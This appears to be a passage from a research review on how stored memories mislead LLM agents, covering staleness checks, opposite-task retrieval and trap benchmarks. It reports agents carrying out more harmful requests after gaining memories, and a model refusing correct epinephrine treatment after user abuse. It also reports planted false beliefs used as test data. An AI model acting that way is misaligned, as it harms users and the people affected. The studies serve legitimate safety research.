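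Some of this benchmark's intended answers are debatable. In one scenario, a bark scorpion driven indoors by dry heat turns up in the user's boot, which is meant to show that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user could be travelling, so an answer marked wrong may sometimes be reasonably cautious.

Later scores are higher, but they come from a different test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied experience-following) adapted the indirect scenarios for an agent that leaves a team and returns after its colleagues have changed the plan. Its system compares what the agent remembers with what happened while it was away. The system scored 88.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, but the best comparison method scored 70.3, also well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46 per cent average on the original indirect scenarios. In a smaller test with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored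 80.6 per cent and TRACE 58.9, but CUPMem used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE.

### Withdrawing what was inferred from an old item

Replacing an outdated item does not remove the conclusions the agent drew from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of Anti-Persistence) address this in *PACMI* with an idea from truth maintenance systems. These older AI programs record the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it when a reason fails.

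PACMI stores links between items. In its hotel example, a memory supports a claim, which the agent uses to make a decision. Suppose the memory is "Hotel X has rooms on January 10", the claim is "Hotel X suits this trip", and the decision is to recommend the hotel. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on that date.

A model identifies the memory that the news contradicts, and the software marks it as superseded. The software then follows the links to the claim and decision that depend on that memory, marking the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only. A memory about another hotel stays active, no matter how similar its wording, because it does not depend on the outdated one. When the agent searches for current information, active items rank higher, but the old text remains available for questions about the past.

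The same procedure could work for the calendar, where the agent's first run supports the lesson about "attendees". Once the agent learned about "guests", the software would mark that lesson as superseded and flag any script that used it.

On a benchmark of 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best comparison system made 29. Most of the advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without this step, errors on the 100 questions with such an assumption rose from 3 to 50. Turning off the propagation of changes along the links raised total errors from 3 to only 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

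Propagation has little opportunity to help in the benchmark. Each case has only six old memories, and the agent receives five items for each question, so it usually sees the new evidence anyway. Propagation might help more with a larger memory bank.

The bigger obstacle is that people supplied the links in advance, whereas a real agent would have to record them itself. Software can log which items were in the model's input when it wrote a lesson, but the log would include items that had no influence on the lesson. A conclusion may also have several independent reasons, so losing one does not necessarily make it wrong. PACMI's "needs verification" state allows for this, but every case in the benchmark has the same simple chain.

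### An old fact next to its replacement

PACMI keeps outdated items, so they can still reach the model. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm an old fact does when the model is also given its replacement. The model received four numbered statements and an instruction that later ones replace earlier ones. In one example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer under that instruction is Kyd.

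For each of 74 questions, the first version of the input contained the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the second version, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated facts. Accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 per cent with Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer. Both versions had four statements, so the new errors cannot be due to a longer input.

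However, the old statements often match what the model learned in training. Beaumarchais did write the play, so the model may have given the old answer because of its training rather than because of the stored statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate these explanations.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts that changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. Without any stored statements, the two models tested gave the current answer only 9 and 24 per cent of the time, so familiarity with the facts probably mattered less. Murshed compared a memory that had deleted older versions of each fact with one that also returned them. For each of 468 questions, both memories returned the same statement first, and that statement was the current one 98.9 per cent of the time.

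| Model | Old versions deleted | Old versions returned | Old versions returned, with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3 | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9 | 68.4 | 95.7 |

Old versions sharply lowered accuracy when the statements had no dates, but showing the year of each statement removed nearly all of the harm. In *Experience Rot*, adding a version number to the memory file raised success after a change only from 72 to 77 per cent. A date lets a model choose between two statements it can see, but an agent with only an old note has to look for a newer one.

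A memory system can also detect that a fact is outdated but fail to use that information when searching. Murshed found that Graphiti, an open-source memory system, marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. A model answering 150 questions from the search results was right 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent when the search put valid facts first.

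### GitHub Copilot's check against the code

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a deployed memory that checks notes against their sources. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how an agent stores a note with citations to the lines of code that support it. For example, an agent reviewing a change might notice the same version number in three files. It would then store the rule that the three must match, a reason for the rule, and the location of each number.

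An agent that later receives the note is instructed to read the cited lines in the current code before relying on the note. If the code contradicts the note, the agent should store a corrected one. If the note is still accurate and useful, the agent should save it again with a new date. GitHub chose this method over regularly cleaning the whole memory because reading a few lines takes little effort, and the correct version of a note can depend on which branch of the code the agent is using.

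According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also deletes a memory entry after 28 days without use, and a successful check may restart that period. Notes about a user's preferences can't be checked against code, so Copilot has to judge whether they still apply. The feature was still in public preview in March, when GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the wider release.

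To test the checks, GitHub planted false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but it does not say how many tests it ran. Many stale notes would be harder to catch than these, because a stale note may cite a line that still exists and looks relevant.

In a trial, developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 per cent when it did not. With memory, positive feedback on the review agent's comments rose from 75 to 77 per cent. GitHub reports that both differences are statistically significant. But the trial compared Copilot with and without memory, so it does not show how much the checks contributed.

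The checks also depend on the agent following its instructions, and agents in *Experience Rot* often ignored a standing instruction to read the documentation. Copilot's citations make checking easier because the agent knows where to look, but the cited lines may not be enough to confirm the lesson. For example, an agent can see that all three version numbers match, but the rule that they must match may have changed in a part of the project that the note does not cite.

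## Checking that a lesson applies before acting on it

A lesson can be accurate, current and on the right subject, and still make an agent fail because it fits the new task poorly. Such a lesson would pass GitHub's check, because the source supports it.

In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chatbot's memories. They used only questions from three benchmarks whose retrieved memories were accurate and relevant. The chatbot answered 96.0 per cent of them correctly without the memories and 77.3 per cent with them. Adding the memories made 19.4 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong, and every new error agreed with the memory. If the longer input had merely distracted the model, some of the errors should have disagreed with the memory. The percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 75 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

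Ning and colleagues give one example in which the model remembers that the user is a cardiologist. The memory helps the model choose how technical an explanation should be, but it is no reason to recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favour another. They conclude that nobody can judge the risk of a memory from its content alone.

### The right procedure for the opposite task

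Similarity search is especially likely to confuse tasks with opposite goals. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Hermes, an open-source agent with its own persistent memory, on ScienceWorld tasks about finding a living thing. An agent without memory solved these tasks, but Hermes retrieved the steps for a similar task with the opposite goal and followed them exactly. It was penalised, scoring −100 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The retrieved steps may well have been those for finding a non-living thing, another ScienceWorld task whose description differs by little more than one word.

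Zhu and colleagues' own system, STRATA, tags each stored procedure with its operation and its object. The match between tags makes up 30 per cent of the similarity score, and the rest comes from the wording. The software divides the number of shared tags by the number of different tags:

```
task: cool tin     stored: cool tin     2/2 × 0.30 = 0.30
task: cool tin     stored: heat tin     1/3 × 0.30 = 0.10
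task: cool tin     stored: cool lead    1/3 × 0.30 = 0.10
```

In this invented example, an exact match on the tags ranks highest, but the tags do not distinguish the wrong operation from a harmless change of metal. If the memory contains no procedure for cooling tin, the heating procedure could easily rank first because of the wording.

STRATA therefore links procedures whose operations are opposites. When the software retrieves one, it follows the link to retrieve the other and adds a warning not to confuse the two. Linked procedures can involve different objects, since a procedure for melting lead can mislead an agent that has to freeze tin. The table gives average scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

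| | No memory | STRATA without these links | Links added by hand | Links added by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 80.6 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld | 84.0 | 89.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| WebArena | 34.4 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The links helped most in the two simulators, where heating and cooling are common, and made little difference on websites. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the links work for the intended reason. But the ScienceWorld test has only 23 tasks. One task whose score rises from −100 to 100 raises the average by 8.7 points, so two such tasks would account for nearly all of the 18-point gain.

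The system also has to be given its pairs of opposites. Zhu and colleagues supplied two, heating and cooling, and creating and deleting. Neither pair covers living and non-living things, so the higher average does not show that the links would have prevented Hermes's failure. In three tasks designed as traps, the software delivered the right warning every time, but avoiding the trap still depended on the model following the warning.

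### Successful runs with unusable commands

A record can also match the task and its goal exactly but contain commands that the game no longer accepts. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that retrieved ten successful runs for each of ALFWorld's 134 test games from an earlier setup in which some commands had a different form. The table gives the percentage of games that two sizes of Qwen2.5 won.

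| What the agent received | Average tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved runs | | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Full runs | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Full runs, cut short | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full runs, commands corrected | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Action list from the same runs as MATE | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |

The smaller model won 27 games with the full runs instead of 97. Shortening the runs barely helped, so length was not the main problem. The model won 110 games after software replaced the old commands, even though this changed only 19 of 877 action lines.

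MATE, Li and colleagues' system, makes the same corrections. It also removes old instructions, records what the agent observed before and after each action, and keeps the result under a token limit. These additions saved many tokens, but MATE did not do significantly better than a bare list of actions. The agent won 12 more games with MATE than without retrieved runs when it used the smaller model, and 8 more when it used the larger one. Only the larger model's gain was statistically significant.

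The harm disappeared when the retrieved runs used the current commands. With these runs, the smaller model won 79.9 per cent of games using the full text and 76.9 per cent using MATE. Li and colleagues conclude that agents should adapt records selectively. MATE corrects only the commands listed in a table of old and new forms that people prepared beforehand. Even without such a table, software could compare the commands in a retrieved record with the current list and flag any that do not match.

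### Old methods and false beliefs

In the ALFWorld runs, the unusable part was a command, which software can find. A method of reasoning that no longer applies is harder to detect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind *Anti-Persistence*, built 1,050 test cases of this kind for *MemTrapBench*. Each has a conversation of 18 to 40 turns, followed by a related question that the model can answer without the conversation.

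Most of the cases test what Wang and colleagues call reasoning fixation, in which the model keeps using an earlier method after the task has changed. In one case, the conversation includes a puzzle about combining 6, 8, 6 and 8 to make 24. Its solution, (6 × 8) / (8 − 6), uses only basic arithmetic. The final question gives the numbers 0, 2, 2 and 8. Without the earlier conversation, a model used the factorial 0! = 1 to get 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24. With the earlier puzzle in memory, it used only basic arithmetic and answered 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 = 24, but the left side equals 32.

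In another case, a user angrily criticises the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. The model then refuses to recommend it for another, otherwise healthy child with a severe allergic reaction, even though it is the correct treatment. When Wang and colleagues removed the abuse from such cases but kept the medical facts, the average score rose from 69.4 to 84.3, close to the average of 86.7 without memory.

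The other 200 cases test belief distortion, in which a false statement from the conversation changes what the model accepts as true. One conversation defines "teratogenic effects" as "enhanced developmental plasticity", although the term means birth defects. The final question is whether a drug with teratogenic effects is reassuring. Because these cases test false memories, they do not show that true memories can also be dangerous.

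GPT-5.2 graded each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table shows scores averaged over the four kinds of case, with the range across five ways of supplying the conversation, either whole or through a memory system.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2 | 54.7 to 71.2 | 14 to 30 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.8 | 62.9 to 71.0 | 11 to 19 points |

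A longer input does not explain the losses. On a subset of questions where the task changes, the score was 92.3 without memory, 94.4 with a similar conversation that contained no trap, and 31.1 with the trap. But the conversations with traps were designed to mislead, and Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so the losses do not measure how often memory misleads a model in ordinary use.

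Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to watch for such traps and tested it on a sample of 200 cases, with the full conversation and with two memory systems. The instruction raised Gemini's scores by 11.3 to 14.9 points and Qwen's by 2.5 to 4.2. These gains equal between about half and nearly all of Gemini's loss on the whole benchmark, but only a sixth to two-fifths of Qwen's. The instruction did not lower scores on LongMemEval, a standard test of conversational memory. It lists the same four kinds of trap that the benchmark contains, so it would probably help less with unanticipated kinds of error.

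### What a warning costs

An instruction to be suspicious can also make an agent ignore good advice. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) measured this on 231 browser tasks, each with a correct route and a plausible wrong one. Its benchmark is also called MemTrapBench but is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' conversations, and its authors did not develop REM. For each task, Chen and colleagues prepared a helpful memory and a misleading one, and used a memory from a different task as a control. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the agent could see the memory at every step.

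| Model | No memory | Helpful | Misleading | From another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 36.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 53.2 | 1.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 31.2 |

The stronger models lost more because they started with higher success rates and the misleading memory reduced every model to a low one, not because they followed bad advice more readily. In a related experiment on 77 WebArena tasks, all five models tested followed the misleading memory in their first action between 63 and 72 per cent of the time. In tests with the two Qwen models, only 7 to 15 per cent of the runs diverted by a misleading memory returned to the path the agent took without memory.

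Chen and colleagues then told Qwen3.5-27B to verify a memory before acting on it. This reduced the harm from misleading memories by 17.2 points, but also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11.0. Whether the warning is worthwhile therefore depends on how many of the retrieved memories are misleading. If w is that share and all the others are helpful, the two effects cancel out when

```
17.2 × w = 11.0 × (1 − w)
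       w = 11.0 / 28.2 = 0.39
```

On these figures, the warning improves the average only if more than 39 per cent of the memories are misleading.

In a method that worked better, the agent first attempted each task without memory and retried with a helpful memory only if it failed. Qwen3.5-27B completed 53.7 per cent of the browser tasks this way and 53.2 per cent when it always had the memory. The difference was larger on the WebArena tasks, where it completed 50.6 per cent this way, 41.6 per cent when it always had the memory and 40.3 per cent with no memory. Retrying without memory added only two or three points, so most of the gain did not come from having a second chance.

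The method protects performance on tasks the agent can already do, because it shows the agent a memory only after an attempt has failed. But it needs a reliable signal of failure and an environment the agent can reset. The WebArena result may also be inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose those 77 tasks for their sensitivity to memory.

### The causes of 355 failures

These experiments used memories that researchers had written or selected. Lee and colleagues instead examined the 355 failures mentioned earlier, which arose when agents used five memory systems. In each case, the agent had solved the same task in all three runs without memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a run without memory, found the first turn where the two differed, and assigned a cause to the failure.

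| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was valid but did not apply to the task | 41 |
| The item was valid but the agent misused it | 45 |
| The agent followed one item and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any stored item | 171 |

The first four causes, in which the agent had followed a stored item, account for 184 failures. Many of the other 171 may be due to chance. The model relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure.

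Wrong stored items accounted for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of the 68 with Agent Workflow Memory. In another 24 of the Agent Workflow Memory failures, the agent applied a valid workflow to an unsuitable task or in the wrong way. Checking lessons for accuracy before storing them would therefore help some systems much more than others.

According to one of ExpeL's wrong rules, the ALFWorld chore of examining an object under a lamp is finished once the object is next to the lit lamp. An agent that followed this rule failed a game it could otherwise win. The run the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent had received only the rule.

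### Keeping the source run within reach

Lee and colleagues designed WikiTrace to let the agent make this comparison. It has three linked layers. The top layer contains short lessons, at most three from each run, that state what to do, when to do it, and whether the run succeeded. Each lesson links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and both link to the unchanged trajectory. WikiTrace never merges or rewrites lessons, so each keeps a single source.

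At the start of a task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source run if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson. It should also consult a source run whenever an action fails. The runs are ordinary files, so the agent can search them for a particular fact, such as the format of a command.

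In one test, an agent had conflicting lessons about PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks. A lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, found that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. Another agent, which had the same lessons but no access to the runs, followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Lee and colleagues compared the systems on eight sets of tasks, with three trials of each. The tasks covered household chores, science experiments, crafting, simulated apps and customer service. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and drew their memories from 38 to 54 training runs per benchmark.

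| | Average score | Regression (% of solved tasks lost) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7 (rerun) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5 |

Lessons alone scored 7.5 points higher than no memory, and WikiTrace, which adds access to the source runs, scored another 3.2 points higher, for a total gain of 10.7. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. The largest difference was on PlanCraft tasks with unfamiliar target items, where the score was 56.3 without memory, 73.0 with lessons alone and 81.3 with WikiTrace, though scores on those tasks varied widely between trials. On the customer-service tasks, the score was 86.8 without memory, 85.1 with lessons alone and 88.2 with WikiTrace, but chance could explain differences of that size.

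The failure analysis supports the same conclusion. The judging model attributed 26 failures to a wrong or inapplicable item when the agent had only lessons, and 13 with WikiTrace.

### When looking at the source helped

In the three text-based games, the agent opened a source in 22 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 44 per cent on hard ones. It did so most often as a routine check, and in those cases WikiTrace scored 3.4 points higher than lessons alone on the same tasks. When something had gone wrong or the agent doubted a lesson, the difference was 10.4 points. The largest difference, 17.3 points, came when an action had failed and the agent searched past runs for a specific fact.

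The agent chose when to look, so runs with and without a search differ in other ways too. WikiTrace also outscored lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the group of tasks, in runs where the agent opened no files, so the files' contents cannot explain that difference. The instructions may have made the agent more careful, since it reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer lessons in those runs. Agents with lessons alone were not told to consult sources, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the files from that of the instruction.

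WikiTrace cost 17 per cent more per task than lessons alone. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a second model, it averaged 92.7 on three sets of tasks, compared with 90.9 for lessons alone and 71.2 for no memory. The method suits a small memory bank because the agent has to read every lesson at the start. A link also does not help correct a lesson when the run is misleading, for example when an agent succeeds by luck.

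### Harmless experience and harmful requests

A lesson on how to do a task doesn't establish whether the agent should do it. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons from harmless tasks make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. They are from the group that replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with nonsense.

Seven models built memories with Agent Workflow Memory, some from WebArena tasks and some from safe household chores. The models then received harmful requests, with three retrieved items at each step. GPT-4o judged whether they had carried out each request. The table shows the percentage of requests that four of the models carried out before and after they had a memory.

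| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The percentage rose for all seven models on all three tests, by between 1.8 and 14 points. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance, but all 21 comparisons would be very unlikely to go the same way by chance. Tests with ReasoningBank gave similar results. The percentage rose early and did not return to its starting level, and retrieving more items raised it further.

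Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a retrieved item had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In many, the item was a procedure, such as lighting a fire, that is safe in most settings but was dangerous in the current one. In others, it was a routine sequence, such as opening something and putting an object inside. Such lessons describe how to continue a task but not when to stop.

Part of the increase has a different explanation. On the household test, 18 to 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the retrieved item showed the agent the correct output format. The agent could then complete a harmful task that it had previously failed for technical reasons, but it was not necessarily more willing to do so.

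To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with an equal amount of additional general instructions. GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the BrowserART requests with ReasoningBank, 38 per cent with the longer instructions and 37 per cent with neither, so length alone had little effect. However, the group's earlier results with nonsense raise the possibility that any text presented as past experience would encourage the agent to act, and this comparison does not rule that out.

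When the memory also contained records of the agent refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o carried out fewer harmful requests but succeeded less often on harmless tasks. The experiments ran in simulated environments with at most 800 steps of accumulated experience, so they do not show what would happen over months of use. Zhao and colleagues did not include settings where several agents work together.

### An ordered check for one lesson

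The checks in these studies can be combined into a sequence for a single retrieved lesson. Researchers have tested parts of the sequence separately, but its overall effect is unknown. Running every check on every lesson would be slow. WikiTrace's results suggest that checking is most useful after an action has failed or when the agent has a reason to doubt the lesson. Checking also makes sense before any action the agent cannot undo.

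In this example, the earlier rule "To put a mug away, take it straight to the cabinet" is retrieved for the task "put a clean mug in cabinet".

1. Find the source. The agent opens the run that produced the lesson and checks what the task was, whether the attempt succeeded, and who or what judged it. The mug rule came from the task "put a mug in cabinet", and the game itself confirmed the success. If the run failed, the lesson is partly a guess about the reason. If there is no run to open, the agent should treat the lesson as an untested suggestion.

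2. List the conditions. These are the things that had to be true for the lesson to work in that run, including any that the lesson leaves out. The mug rule worked because the task did not require the mug to be clean, hot or cold, and because the game accepted the commands that the agent used.

3. Compare the conditions with the present task. A different kitchen does not matter here, but the word "clean" breaks the first condition. The agent can then correct the rule without any test, by washing the mug before going to the cabinet. Other differences to look for are an opposite goal and a command that is missing from the current list. If the request could cause harm, the agent should decide whether to carry it out without counting the lesson as a reason to proceed.

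4. If there is still doubt, run a cheap test. A good test is an action that the agent can undo and that has a different result depending on whether the lesson is right. In ALFWorld, the agent could put the mug in the cabinet and see whether the game signals success. If it does not, the agent can take the mug out and wash it. Sending an email or permanently deleting a file is not a cheap test, so the agent should try the action on a copy or ask the user. If the environment can be reset, the agent can attempt the task without the lesson and use it only after a failure.

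5. Interpret the result narrowly. If the mug is in the cabinet and the game does not signal success, the rule is wrong for tasks that ask for a clean mug. It may still be right for tasks that do not, so the agent should add the missing condition and keep the rule. If the game rejects the command, the agent should first check for a simpler cause, such as a misspelled object or a closed door. A success means that the lesson was good enough for this task, and one success could be luck. The software should store the result with a link to the original run, so that an agent that retrieves the rule later can examine both.
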